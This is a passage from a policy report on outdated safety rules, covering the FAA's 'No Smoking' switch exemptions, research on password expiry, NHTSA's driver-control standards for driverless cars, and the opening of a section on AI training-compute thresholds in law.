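The two-year limit kept bringing the subject back to the FAA, but at each renewal the agency had to decide only whether one airline should stay exempt. Nobody had to decide whether to keep the rule. When the FAA began to issue longer exemptions, it reduced the paperwork, which had been one of the few remaining incentives to fix the rule.

### United's grounded aircraft

On February 12, 2024, United Airlines took its five Airbus A321neos out of service because software kept the "No Smoking" sign lit and their crews couldn't turn it off. The FAA had given United an exemption in 2020, but Gizmodo reported that it covered only the aircraft types United had listed at the time. The airline started flying the A321neo in December 2023 without adding it to the list.

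United asked for an exemption that afternoon, and by the evening the FAA had agreed to let the aircraft fly while it considered the request. The aviation news site PaxEx.Aero (2024) quoted the agency as calling the matter "a non-safety issue". United used other aircraft in the meantime, so the grounding caused a handful of delays and no cancellations.

Allegiant and Frontier had filed similar requests within the previous few days, and Frontier seemed to acknowledge that aircraft it was already flying didn't comply. More airlines applied over the following weeks, and the FAA approved all their requests, as PaxEx.Aero reported that August.

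The grounding also showed that an exemption's scope can go out of date, just as the rule did. United's list of aircraft types was accurate in 2020 but incomplete by the end of 2023. The airline therefore had to keep track of both an obsolete rule and the exact limits of its exemption from it.

### The direct final rule of August 2024

On August 23, 2024, the FAA made the switch optional, citing the accumulated burden of exemptions and equivalent-safety findings. Its explanation doesn't mention United, though the timing suggests that the grounding may have pushed the agency to act.

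US law allows an agency with good cause to skip the usual proposal, for instance when the change is so minor that the public has no particular interest in it. The FAA used a procedure called a direct final rule, in which the agency immediately publishes the final text and its effective date, and invites comments before that date. If an adverse comment arrives, the agency must announce this before the effective date, and it may withdraw the rule and start again with either an ordinary proposal or a revised direct final rule. If no adverse comment arrives, the rule takes effect as planned.

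The FAA considers a comment adverse only if the commenter explains why the rule is inappropriate, or why it would be ineffective or unacceptable without a change. A suggested addition doesn't count unless the commenter shows that the rule would fail without it. A request to amend some other regulation doesn't count either.

The FAA's *Modernization of Passenger Information Requirements Relating to "No Smoking" Sign Illumination* (2024) describes the only three comments the agency received. Three were enough because the procedure checks for serious objections and has no minimum number of responses. Airlines for America, the airlines' trade association, supported the change. A member of the public welcomed it and suggested that the FAA use direct final rules more often where exemptions have piled up, giving EXIT signs as an example. The FAA replied that EXIT signs were outside the rule's scope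 but that it might deal with them later. Another member of the public wanted the "No Smoking" signs removed altogether but gave no reason to keep the switch compulsory, which is presumably why the FAA didn't withdraw the rule.

The amendment took effect on October 22, 60 days after publication and 32 years after the first equivalent-safety finding. The formal work of changing a regulation therefore explains little of the delay. The fast procedure was not new either. In 1995, the year of Delta's exemption, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on how to make and apply rules, had recommended expedited procedures for uncontroversial rules. Some passengers could still smoke on international flights that year, so the FAA might have hesitated to call the change minor. After the full ban in 2000, it had no obvious reason to hesitate.

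### What the FAA kept

Under the amended section 25.791, a large aircraft must have at least one placard or lit sign that tells everyone in the cabin if smoking is prohibited. A lit sign must either have a control for the crew or stay on throughout the aircraft's operation. Some customers will still need a switch. On a private flight where the operator allows smoking, a sign that was always on would be wrong for much of the journey, and the crew could not use it to tell passengers when to put out their cigarettes. The switch still serves its original purpose on those flights, so abolishing it everywhere would have been a mistake.

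The FAA also kept the sign itself, for much the same reason it keeps the ashtray. It wrote in the Federal Register that some passengers "may wish to smoke despite the prohibition" and that the sign continuously reminds them of the ban. A commenter who wanted the signs removed reasonably pointed out that the FAA prohibits many things on aircraft without a lit sign for each. The FAA answered that smoking is potentially hazardous and that the signs "continue to be an effective reminder". It offered no evidence that they are effective, and almost everyone who boards an airliner today must already know about the ban.

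Even so, there is more reason to keep the sign than the switch. The sign addresses a hazard that still exists, and travellers who aren't sure whether the ban covers vaping can at least refer to it, as can flight attendants arguing with a smoker. The operating rules also require passengers to obey the sign when it is lit, a legal function that the FAA didn't mention in its reply. The switch could only turn the sign off, which would have been a small hazard on a smoke-free flight because an unlit "No Smoking" sign suggests that smoking is allowed.

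### Exemptions as a warning signal

The FAA could tell from its own files that the switch was obsolete. ACUS's *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017) advises agencies that have approved "a large number of similar waivers or exemptions" to consider revising the regulation. It also recommends writing rules so that exemptions aren't routinely necessary. ACUS accepts that revising a rule takes resources, but says that exempting some parties and not others can be unfair or look unfair. The FAA had been exempting airlines from the switch requirement for 22 years when ACUS published this advice, and it took another seven years to act on the problem.

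The 57 exemptions matter because the applicants all asked for the same thing for the same reason: a permanently lit sign is at least as safe when nobody may smoke. By 2024 the FAA had accepted this argument and saw "no benefit" in making each applicant prove it again. If the airlines had obtained exemptions for unrelated reasons, the rule might have been sound and a poor fit only in unusual cases.

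Even a long run of similar waivers can be a sign of danger. The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, when a seal failed in one of its booster rockets. Hot gas had damaged these seals, called O-rings, on earlier flights. After one case of damage, NASA imposed a launch constraint in July 1985, so the shuttle couldn't fly until someone resolved or waived the problem. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the booster project manager who imposed the constraint then "regularly waived" it, six times in a row before Challenger's last flight. The senior officials responsible for the launch didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

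The FAA exempted airlines because the reason for the switch had gone, whereas NASA waived the launch constraint while inspections were still finding the problem that had prompted it. Someone who looked only at the number of waivers could miss this difference and conclude that the constraint, like the switch, had become a formality. The table of O-ring damage compiled by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident records erosion on four of the six flights between the constraint and the disaster. The project's managers believed that the seals had enough margin to survive the erosion. It also matters who grants the waiver. The FAA doesn't operate airliners, and it publishes its exemptions, while the NASA manager was waiving a constraint on his own project without the knowledge of the people who needed to know.

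So many similar exemptions are a good reason to review a rule before deciding whether to delete it. The reviewer should read the justifications for the exemptions, then check what happened to the exempt parties. The rule on EXIT signs would be a useful test. Passengers still need to find the exits, so if the FAA has granted many exemptions from that rule, the most likely explanation is that it is too specific about what the signs look like. The remedy would be to allow more designs.

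A count of exemptions can also miss pointless rules, because people apply for exemptions from rules that get in their way. A pointless rule that takes almost no effort to follow may never attract a petition. The lavatory announcement tied to the moment the "No Smoking" sign goes off is probably one of these, since a crew can satisfy it with one sentence before take-off. Some airlines also seem to have broken the switch rule without realising it, and a breach that nobody notices doesn't appear in the count.

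## Compulsory password changes

An airline that found the "No Smoking" switch pointless could ask the FAA for an exemption, but an employee whose password expires every 90 days usually has nobody to ask. The manager who set the limit may not believe in it either. Researchers tested password expiry in 2010 and found that it often failed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose advice many organisations follow, recommended against it in 2017 and prohibited it in 2025. Many organisations still make passwords expire, partly because auditors and customers ask for it.

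### Why passwords expired

The *Department of Defense Password Management Guideline* (Brand and Makey, 1985) gave two reasons for changing passwords. A change limits the number of guesses an attacker can make at any one password, and it ends the access of anyone who has stolen the password unnoticed. The guideline recommended a maximum lifetime of one year, or less if there was a known threat.

It also included a formula for the risk from guessing:

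P = L × R / S

P is the chance that an attacker guesses the password during its lifetime, L is the lifetime, R is the number of guesses the attacker can make per day, and S is the number of possible passwords. In the guideline's main example, an attacker on a slow telephone connection makes 8.5 guesses a minute, or 12,240 a day. A password of random letters needed nine characters to keep the attacker's chance of success to about one in a million, whether the password was used for six months or a year. Brand and Makey concluded that the lifetime "is not the critical factor here" as long as people changed their passwords at least once a year. So even in 1985, the arithmetic was little reason to require a change every 60 or 90 days.

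The guideline also recommended that computers generate all passwords, because people choose ones that are easy to guess. Organisations that later adopted expiry mostly let people choose their own, which removed a condition that made expiry useful.

### How long guessing takes

An eight-character password drawn at random from the 94 symbols on a keyboard has 94⁸ possibilities, or about 6.1 quadrillion. Passwords that people choose are much more predictable. NIST's *Electronic Authentication Guideline* estimated that a user-chosen eight-character password has about 18 bits of entropy, equivalent to a random pick from 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possibilities. If the system rejects dictionary words and requires capitals and symbols, the estimate rises to 30 bits, or about 1.1 billion possibilities. NIST called its method a very rough rule of thumb.

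The guessing rate depends on the kind of attack. In an online attack, the attacker submits each guess to the login page. In an offline attack, the attacker has stolen a file of hashes, which are scrambled versions of the passwords, and can test guesses against them on their own computer. The table shows how long it takes to try every possible password.

| Eight-character password | Online in 1985: 8.5 guesses a minute | Offline in the 1980s: 10,000 a second | Offline today: 100 billion a second |
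|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.4 billion years | 19,000 years | 17 hours |
| Human choice, no rules | 21 days | 26 seconds | Instant |
| Human choice, with rules | 240 years | 30 hours | A hundredth of a second |

The middle rate comes from *Password Aging*, in which Shein did a similar calculation in 1988 and joked about changing passwords once a century to be safe. The fastest rate is an assumption, but a good graphics card can reach it if the stolen file uses an old, fast hash.

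A 90-day limit is useful only for interrupting attacks that take longer than 90 days but that the attacker could realistically finish. None of the nine results is in that range. The random password would take millennia to crack on slower hardware and less than a day on faster hardware.

Password expiry gives limited protection even against an attack long enough to be interrupted by a password change, because the attacker can start again on the new password. Suppose an attacker needs exactly a year to try every possibility. If the password never changes, the attacker is certain to find it within that year. If the user picks a new random password every three months, the attacker has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the four passwords, and the chance of guessing at least one is 1 − (3/4)⁴, or 68 percent. Daily changes would reduce this only to 63 percent. Making the password one character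 longer would multiply the attacker's work by 94.

Undetected theft is a better reason for expiry, but only if the thief can't work out the new password from the old one.

### The test on expired accounts

Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, tested this at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, where passwords expired every three months. The university gave them 51,141 password hashes from 10,374 defunct accounts used between 2004 and 2009, in chronological order for each account. The accounts gave access to email and payroll, so people had good reason to choose their passwords carefully. The researchers cracked 31,075 of the passwords. For 7,752 accounts, they then knew at least one password and had the hash of a later one.

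The researchers suspected that most people edit their old password instead of inventing a new one, so they listed 534 small edits. These included changing a 1 to a 2, which turns "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2", doubling an exclamation mark, capitalising a letter and moving the digits from the end to the front. Their program applied up to three edits in a row to an old password and checked whether the result matched a later one. They used four-fifths of the accounts to work out which edits the program should try first, then tested it on the remaining fifth.

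In an offline attack, the program found the later password for 41 percent of accounts, in less than three seconds on average. With a shorter list of edits suited to online attacks, it broke 17 percent of accounts in fewer than five guesses on average, few enough to stay under many login limits. The offline figure rose to 63 percent when the owner had already made this kind of edit once.

Strong passwords gave less protection than one would hope. When Zhang and colleagues ranked the accounts by password strength, the program broke 54 percent of the weakest fifth and 22 percent of the next fifth, but at least 40 percent of each of the three strongest fifths. They suggest that people who have worked hard on one good password may not want to make that effort again, but say this explanation needs more testing.

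These results show that expiry is unreliable, though it could still stop some thieves. The program failed on 59 percent of accounts offline, and a thief with no better method would have lost access to those. The researchers expected the program to succeed more often with a longer list of edits. But they had to leave out 2,622 accounts, nearly all because they couldn't crack any of their passwords. If none of those accounts were predictable, the program's offline success rate would fall from 41 to about 31 percent.

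There is little later field evidence. *Revisiting Password Rules* (Zhang-Kennedy, Chiasson and van Oorschot, 2016) reviews newer research that questions whether such rules protect accounts against real attacks, but it doesn't add a second experiment. A useful experiment would compare similar accounts with and without password expiry. The 2010 researchers couldn't do this because every account they had was subject to expiry.

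### How expiry can make security worse

Password expiry may help the attackers it is meant to stop, whereas an unused ashtray doesn't start fires. NIST warns that people tend to choose weaker passwords when they know they will soon have to change them. The 2010 experiment couldn't test this claim because it had no accounts without expiry. If the claim is right, expiry weakens passwords against every attacker in order to shut out a few.

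Systems that stop people from reusing passwords have to keep a record of the old ones. EDUCAUSE Review's *Time for Password Expiration to Die* (2017) points out that an attacker who steals this record has several passwords to crack for each person, and one old password is often enough to predict the current one.

Password expiry can also give managers false confidence. A manager who believes expiry deals with stolen passwords has less reason to pay for a second factor, such as a code from a phone or a hardware key, which would protect the account even while a thief has the password.

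### NIST's change of mind

Bill Burr, the person most often blamed for password rules, wrote the *Electronic Authentication Guideline* with two colleagues at NIST. In *Why Your 'Strong' Password Isn't That Strong*, Reilly (2017) reports that Burr's work dates from 2003 and recommended changing passwords every 90 days. Burr told the Wall Street Journal in 2017, "Much of what I did I now regret." According to The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong*, he had looked for data to base the advice on, found none available, and was under pressure to finish.

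The guideline NIST published in June 2004 is more careful than its reputation suggests. The password sections of the 2006 version contain no 90-day rule. In one worked example people change their passwords every two years, and in another every ten. NIST also predicted in the guideline that people would obey rules about capitals and symbols "in the simplest and most predictable manner", and admitted that it had little data on the passwords people choose.

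The advice to change passwords regularly was already common. *Minimum password requirements* (steve, 2004), a reply to a question on a security mailing list that July, quotes a different NIST document: "Passwords should be changed periodically." Burr probably gets too much of the blame for password expiry, though the guideline did a lot to spread the rules about capitals and symbols.

In 2017 NIST reversed its position. Its new guideline said that organisations "SHOULD NOT require memorized secrets to be changed arbitrarily (e.g., periodically)", but must force a change if there is evidence that someone has compromised the password. Bentham's Gaze, a security research blog at University College London, noted that the reversal largely followed British government guidance from 2015.

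NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) strengthened the wording. Organisations now "SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically", though they must still force a change on evidence of compromise. The earlier "should not" let an organisation keep routine expiry if it had its own reasons, but doing so now breaks the guideline. NIST also banned rules about mixing types of character. Instead, it addresses guessing directly, which expiry never did well, by requiring at least 15 characters when a password is the only protection, a check of each new password against a list of common and stolen ones, and a limit on failed attempts.

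NIST spent almost four years on the whole revision and received nearly 6,000 comments. The prohibition came 15 years after the North Carolina experiment.

### Who still requires changes

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) dropped password expiry from its guidelines in 2020. Over the next three years, Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues surveyed people at German companies three times for *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies* (2023). In the last round, 45 percent of the 80 participants said their companies still used expiry. With so small a sample, the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. Gerlitz and colleagues recruited participants through the BSI's newsletter, whose readers were presumably more likely than most to have heard about the change, so expiry may have been more common at other companies.

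Participants gave two main reasons for keeping password expiry. Some thought it increased security. Others said stakeholders still required it, so a company can have to enforce expiry even after it no longer supports the policy.

The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, has been one source of such requirements. *On Password Expiration* (m33x, 2019) listed PCI DSS and the BSI as supporters of expiry, and NIST and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as opponents. The card industry has since narrowed its rule. Under version 4.0.1, the only active version since the start of 2025, a company must change passwords every 90 days only where a password is the sole protection, and it can instead continuously assess whether each account is safe. In 2025, CIP-007-6, the reliability standard for computers that run the North American power grid, also required password changes at least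 once every 15 months for logins that relied on a password alone.

Both rules are much more defensible than a 90-day limit for everyone. But a contract or an audit checklist may still contain the older, simpler rule, and a supplier usually can't rewrite a customer's checklist.

Auditors have checked password lifetimes for decades. In the 1980s, Branstad and Gallegos's *Auditing Password Usage* showed auditors how to use a new federal password standard to judge a company's controls, including password lifetime. An auditor can read "90 days" off a settings screen in a minute, but finding out whether the company would notice a stolen password would take much longer. The setting is a proxy for good security, and it remained easy to check after there was evidence against expiry. Some auditors know about that evidence. *NIST's New Password Rule Book*, published by their professional association,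 ISACA, described NIST's 2017 rules as potentially less frustrating and more effective, though with trade-offs.

A company may be sensible to comply with a password expiry rule it thinks is useless. If 1,000 employees each lose ten minutes four times a year, the company loses about 670 hours of work, which don't appear in any budget. If it refuses to comply, it may fail an audit or lose a customer, and somebody will have to explain why. If a thief later uses an old password, the manager who abolished expiry will probably be blamed. Fear of blame keeps other safety clutter in place too.

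Organisations can also mistake their own habits for evidence. In 2016 Lorrie Cranor, then chief technologist at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), asked why the agency was telling the public to change passwords often. According to Slashdot's *Frequent password changes are the enemy of security, FTC technologist says*, the social media staff replied that it must be good advice, because the FTC changed its own passwords every 60 days. When Cranor raised the matter with the agency's chief information officer, the officer reasonably asked for research to support the case against regular changes, although the social media staff had recommended them to the public without needing any.

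News outlets also still mark an awareness day each February 1 by advising people to change their passwords. heise online's *Change Your Password Day* calls the day out of date.

### The case for keeping expiry

The best argument for expiry is that it limits how long a stolen password works when nobody detects the theft. It helps against an attacker who wants to keep reading somebody's email for a year, though a defender of the practice quoted by Zhang and colleagues concedes that it doesn't help against one who wants to do all the damage immediately. If no second factor protects the account, a forced change may be the only thing that ever shuts out the long-term attacker.

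NIST's usual reply, that organisations should change passwords when there is evidence of compromise, doesn't cover thefts that leave no evidence. A better reply is that expiry deals with undetected theft slowly and unreliably. If thefts are equally likely at any point in a 90-day cycle, the thief has an average of 45 days before the change, and can often guess the new password afterwards. If the thief used keystroke-recording software that is still on the victim's computer, it will record the new password too.

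Organisations can also make password theft easier to detect. Brand and Makey recommended in 1985 that computers show people the time and place of their last login, so that they could notice if someone else had used their account. Modern systems can look for logins from unfamiliar devices and check passwords against lists of stolen ones. These safeguards leave fewer thefts undetected, which makes password expiry less useful.

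Some systems, such as old industrial equipment, can support neither a second factor nor good monitoring. Password expiry may still be worthwhile there, as long as a computer generates each new password at random, because a thief who has the old password can't use it to predict the new one. The 1985 guideline recommended something close to this.

Under the 2025 wording, a company that has promised one customer to follow NIST and another to change every password every 90 days can no longer keep both promises for the same accounts. If the second promise comes from the card industry's standard, the company can add a second authentication factor, and the 90-day rule will no longer apply. If the customer wrote the rule into the contract, the company will have to persuade the customer to change it, and NIST's prohibition gives it a stronger argument than the 2017 advice did.

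## Driver controls in cars with no driver

Some cars on US roads now have no driver. Many of the vehicle safety rules set by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) exist to help a human driver see out and control the car. NHTSA wants to drop several of them for cars that only software can drive. Few people would defend a rule for keeping the windshield clear when a car has no driver. The dispute is over whether a new requirement should replace it.

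### Standards for a driver's eyes and feet

The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) specify the equipment a new vehicle must have and how well it must work. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA investigates when one appears not to comply, as Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) explains. Unlike the FAA with airliners, NHTSA doesn't approve each model before it goes on sale.

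Several standards assume a human driver sitting in a particular place. *OMB Approves NHTSA FMVSS 135 ADS NPMR* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) quotes the brake standard: "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control." ("ADS" stands for automated driving system.) The wiper standard divides the windscreen into areas using angles from the driver's expected eye position, and wipers must clear a minimum percentage of each area. The tyre standard requires a label on the driver's side, so NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 110 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) proposes putting it on the left when a car has no driver's side. Other standards require mirrors, a rear-view image and a gear display, but no standard requires an accelerator pedal, as NHTSA confirmed for Commercial Carrier Journal's *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*.

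NHTSA complains in a January notice in the Federal Register (2026) that many standards specify tests and hardware suited to the 1970s or 1980s. The section is headed "Vestigial Standards and Regulations", but NHTSA uses "vestigial" more loosely than this report does, since the hazards behind those tests may well remain.

### A gear display, a wiper and a brake pedal

A car must show its driver which gear it is in, because a driver who mistakes reverse for drive can accelerate into something. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) would drop the display in cars without manual controls, where software selects the gear and there is no driver to misread it. The agency concluded that the display doesn't help other people in or around the car either, because they can't tell from the current gear what the car will do next.

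The requirements for wipers and defrosters are harder to dismiss. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 103 and FMVSS No. 104* (2026) proposes to drop both for the same cars, on the grounds that they exist to give a driver a clear view. But rain, frost and dirt can also cover the cameras and other sensors that the software relies on, so the sensors now need the clear view. NHTSA accepts this, and warns that failing to monitor sensors and clear obstructions from them "could constitute a vehicle safety defect". Passengers also have some need to see out, since a person opening a door should know whether a cyclist is coming. The agency expects manufacturers to provide a safe way out, either by letting people see outside or by using sensors to warn them. The proposal doesn't set a pass-or-fail test for sensor clearing or safe exit.

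A brake pedal only lets a driver command braking, and everyone in or near a driverless car still needs the car to brake. In June 2026 NHTSA therefore proposed to separate the pedal requirement from the braking requirement. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, a car that a human can never drive would no longer need a hand or foot control, but it would have to stop within the same distance as before, and the agency would test it by a different procedure. The standard would ensure that the car can stop "when commanded", but not that the software gives the command in time, so a car could meet the standard and still fail to detect a pedestrian.

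### Nuro's delivery vehicle

Before NHTSA proposed any of these changes, a company that wanted to leave out driver equipment had to ask for an exemption. Nuro was the first to get one for an automated vehicle. Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA grants Nuro petition for temporary exemption* (2020) and the agency's notice describe Nuro's R2X as an electric delivery vehicle with no seats, no manual controls and a top speed of 25 miles per hour. It counted as a low-speed vehicle, a class with its own short standard.

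Nuro asked NHTSA to waive three requirements of that standard for two years:

- an exterior mirror on the driver's side, and a second mirror either inside or on the passenger's side;
- a windscreen that meets the federal standard for glazing;
- part of the rear-visibility requirement.

The vehicle had no driver to look in the mirrors or through the windscreen, and no occupants for the windscreen to shelter. Elaine Chao, then the transportation secretary, said such features "no longer make sense" on this kind of vehicle (NHTSA, 2020).

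NHTSA waived only one part of the rear-visibility requirement, the "linger time" rule, which makes the rear-view image go off soon after the vehicle stops reversing so that it doesn't distract the driver. NHTSA's *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* states that the R2X still had to meet the rest. Waiving the whole requirement would have gone too far, because a child standing behind a reversing vehicle is in the same danger whether a person or software is driving.

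The law lets NHTSA grant a temporary exemption on any of several grounds, and Nuro relied on two. The first was that an exemption would make it easier to develop or test a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering its safety. Nuro could use this ground, which is unrelated to automation, because the R2X was electric. The second was that the requirements would prevent Nuro from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that complied. On either ground, the company may sell no more than 2,500 exempt vehicles in any 12 months, and the exemption lasts up to two years before it needs renewing. Two years of sales at that rate gives the 5,000-vehicle limit reported in CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Grants Low-Speed Driverless Delivery Vehicle Safety Exemption* (2020).

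The Department of Transportation said NHTSA wanted "greater oversight of the R2 than typical for an exempt vehicle", so the exemption came with extra conditions. Nuro had to report on how the vehicle operated, including its automated driving system, and consult the communities where it would run. None of the three waived requirements concerned how well the software drove, and NHTSA had no standard for that. But because Nuro needed permission to leave off the mirrors, the agency could ask for information about the software in return.

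### The 2022 rule and the current proposals

In 2018, NHTSA began asking which of its standards hindered automated vehicles. The first resulting rule, published in March 2022, covered occupant protection. It excused vehicles designed never to carry people from the standards that protect occupants, and it rewrote definitions that had assumed a driver. It kept the protections for passengers, who need seat belts whether or not a person is driving. The rule also defined "manually operated driving controls", a phrase the newer proposals depend on.

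Those proposals mostly concern equipment for avoiding a crash. They are part of the Automated Vehicle Framework the Department of Transportation adopted in 2025, and they apply only to cars without manual controls. A car with a steering wheel and pedals must meet every existing standard, even if software does all the driving.

| Standard | Proposed in 2026 | Change for cars without manual controls |
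|---|---|---|
| 102, gear display | March | No display required |
| 103 and 104, defrosters and wipers | March | Neither standard applies |
| 110, tyre label | April | Label goes on the left side |
| 135, brakes | June | No hand or foot control; same stopping distance |
| 108, lights | By December | Software may control indicators and hazard lights; optional turquoise lamp to mark driverless operation |

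None of these proposals is final yet. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the final rules would come before long, according to IT之家's *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地* (2026), a Chinese technology news report from December 3. Until they do, the old standards apply. Rules on mirrors seem to be further behind. Xinhua listed mirrors in September among the subjects the agency had begun work on, but they don't appear in the proposals above. In July, Morrison said the agency would "absolutely" consider ending steering-wheel requirements for driverless cars, according to Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026).

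### Zoox asked and Tesla didn't

Amazon's Zoox followed Nuro's route with a vehicle that carries people. Its robotaxi has two rows of seats facing each other and a top speed of 75 miles per hour. On July 29, 2026, Zoox became the first company with US permission to charge for rides in a vehicle that has no human controls. Roy (2026), in *Exclusive-Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*, reported that Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the next two years but may not sell any to the public. It must tell NHTSA about crashes and about vehicles that stop where they shouldn't, and the agency can adjust the conditions based on how the vehicles perform. Morrison said that Zoox's systems exceeded what the waived equipment standards require, but added that "we still want to make sure that the automated driving system will operate appropriately".

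Other companies are still applying for exemptions. Robomart has asked to be exempted from several requirements for a low-speed vehicle, according to AAMVA's *2026 Federal Rules & Regulation* (2026), a list kept by the association of state motor vehicle authorities. NHTSA has also removed regulatory wording that limited exemptions to vehicles built after a certain date.

Tesla didn't apply. It certified that its Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, met all applicable standards, and put the car into commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026. Tesla's position is that the rules on manual controls don't cover the car, according to DaSilva (2026) in *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe*. NHTSA opened an audit of an estimated 1,000 cars the day service began. It will consider how far Tesla relied on its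 own judgment that some standards were "inapplicable" (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Tesla's extended deadline to reply was October 30, and IT之家 reported no further news by early December. Meanwhile Tesla had started service in Dallas and planned to open in Miami on December 10.

Tesla may be right that a foot control is pointless in a Cybercab, and NHTSA evidently agrees, since it has proposed dropping the requirement. But if a company can decide that a requirement has lost its purpose, it avoids the cap and the reporting conditions that Zoox accepted, and nobody outside the company checks its reasoning first. A new brake rule wouldn't resolve this for cars built before it took effect, because a car has to meet the standards in force when the company built it.

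### Who tests the new driver?

Developers argue that driver equipment adds cost to a driverless car without making it safer, and NHTSA largely agrees. It expects companies to seek exemptions rather than fit a useless gear display, which would produce many near-identical requests, as the "No Smoking" switch did. But the agency hasn't measured the saving. Its March proposals don't estimate costs or benefits, because it can't predict how many of these cars there will be and their designs differ too much from ordinary ones. When NHTSA announced the first of the rule changes, its chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said that removing the requirements would "reduce costs and enhance safety". In the March proposals, the agency makes the weaker and more believable claim that safety won't get worse.

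Consumer Reports, a non-profit organisation that tests products, agrees that the reason for wipers may not apply to a car with no driver. In *CR Comments on FMVSS 103 and 104 for ADS* (2026), it objects that the safety problem remains because removing the driver "shifts that problem" to the car's sensors, and that NHTSA would delete the old requirement without setting a new one for the sensors. It wants a federal "vision test" for automated cars. In its December 2024 survey of 2,130 US adults, 59 percent strongly supported such a test and 20 percent somewhat supported it. The survey is good evidence that people want a test, but not evidence of how NHTSA should write one.

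NHTSA answers that manufacturers remain responsible for defects, and that it can investigate unsafe driving software and oversee recalls. This is a real safeguard, but a weaker one than a standard, which every car has to meet before it goes on sale. A defect case usually starts once cars are on the road and something has gone wrong, and the agency then has to show that the particular fault creates an unreasonable risk.

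The two sides disagree about less than it first appears. Consumer Reports doesn't ask NHTSA to keep the wiper requirement, which would do nothing for a sensor on the roof. Deleting a requirement depends on whether it still reduces a hazard in this kind of car, and adding one depends on whether any hazard, old or new, lacks an adequate safeguard. NHTSA can delete the gear display requirement without replacing it. It can also delete the brake pedal requirement, because the stopping distance requirement stays. Deleting the wiper requirement is reasonable too, but it leaves open whether dirty sensors need a new requirement.

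The driver's competence matters more than any of these items, and the old standards never covered it. They regulated the car, while the states tested the driver's eyesight and skill before issuing a licence. Some states, including California, require permits for driverless cars, but no federal standard tests whether the software can see and drive well enough. Consumer Reports is in effect asking for a licensing test for software, which would be needed even if every robotaxi had wipers.

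NHTSA has said that it wants a safety standard for automated driving. In December 2020, it asked for public comment on how to define and assess that safety. Nearly six years later, the regulatory agenda published by OMB, the White House budget office, still listed a plan to seek comment on how to assess it. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the administration was developing requirements for how automated cars behave on the road, and a national strategy in September promised the first competency standards. NHTSA and an industry group are now designing tests that recreate complicated traffic with many vehicles and dummy pedestrians. NHTSA has tried out the intersection tests with several unnamed companies.

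NHTSA is further along in deleting old requirements than in writing a competence standard for driving software, partly because deletion is much easier. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* points out that the change to the wiper standards amounts to one clause excepting vehicles without manual controls. The law requires a competence standard to be objective and repeatable, and the standard must also be a useful measure of software that will meet situations not included in the test. A hasty version could become a bad proxy that companies train their software to pass. These difficulties are a fair reason for NHTSA to take its time over the competence standard, but they don't justify requiring gear displays until it is ready.

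The order still matters, because the old requirements had a useful side effect. A company that wanted to leave out the pedals had to ask NHTSA for an exemption, and the agency could then cap its fleet and demand reports about its software. NHTSA expects that individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary" once it has amended the standards. If exemptions end, the cap and the conditions attached to them would end too. Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the agency also withdrew its plan for AV STEP, a voluntary programme for overseeing automated vehicles, on the same day as the brake proposal. For a while, companies may be able to put any number of these cars on the road with no competence test and less federal oversight than Zoox has now.

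Even so, the exemption process was never a good way to check software, because it in effect treated a missing steering wheel as the sign of risk. An automated car that keeps its steering wheel needs no exemption, so it escapes the cap and the conditions however badly it drives. NHTSA could drop the requirement for driver equipment now and, until it has a test for the software, apply Zoox's reporting conditions to every automated car.

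## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. The European Union, California and New York have each written one into law, treating training compute as the sign of a risky model, much as NHTSA's exemption process relied on the missing steering wheel. Training compute is easy to check, but it is becoming a less reliable way to identify dangerous models, and people who call the thresholds outdated disagree about whether to raise or lower them.

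### Why lawmakers count operations

Training a model means adjusting a huge set of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts its training data well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplications and additions, used in this process. A slow computer that runs for a year can therefore use as much training compute as a fast one that runs for a week.

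Lawmakers worry about the harm a finished model could do or help someone do, such as making a biological weapon. That harm is hard to measure, and can't be measured before the model exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the standard case for counting the operations used in training instead. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, because using tens of thousands of chips requires planning. The company that rents out the chips can check the total without seeing the model. The limit is also hard to evade, since with a given set of methods, less computation produces a weaker model, whereas a developer might more easily adjust a model to score just under the limit on a test. And because computation costs money, a high threshold spares universities and start-ups.

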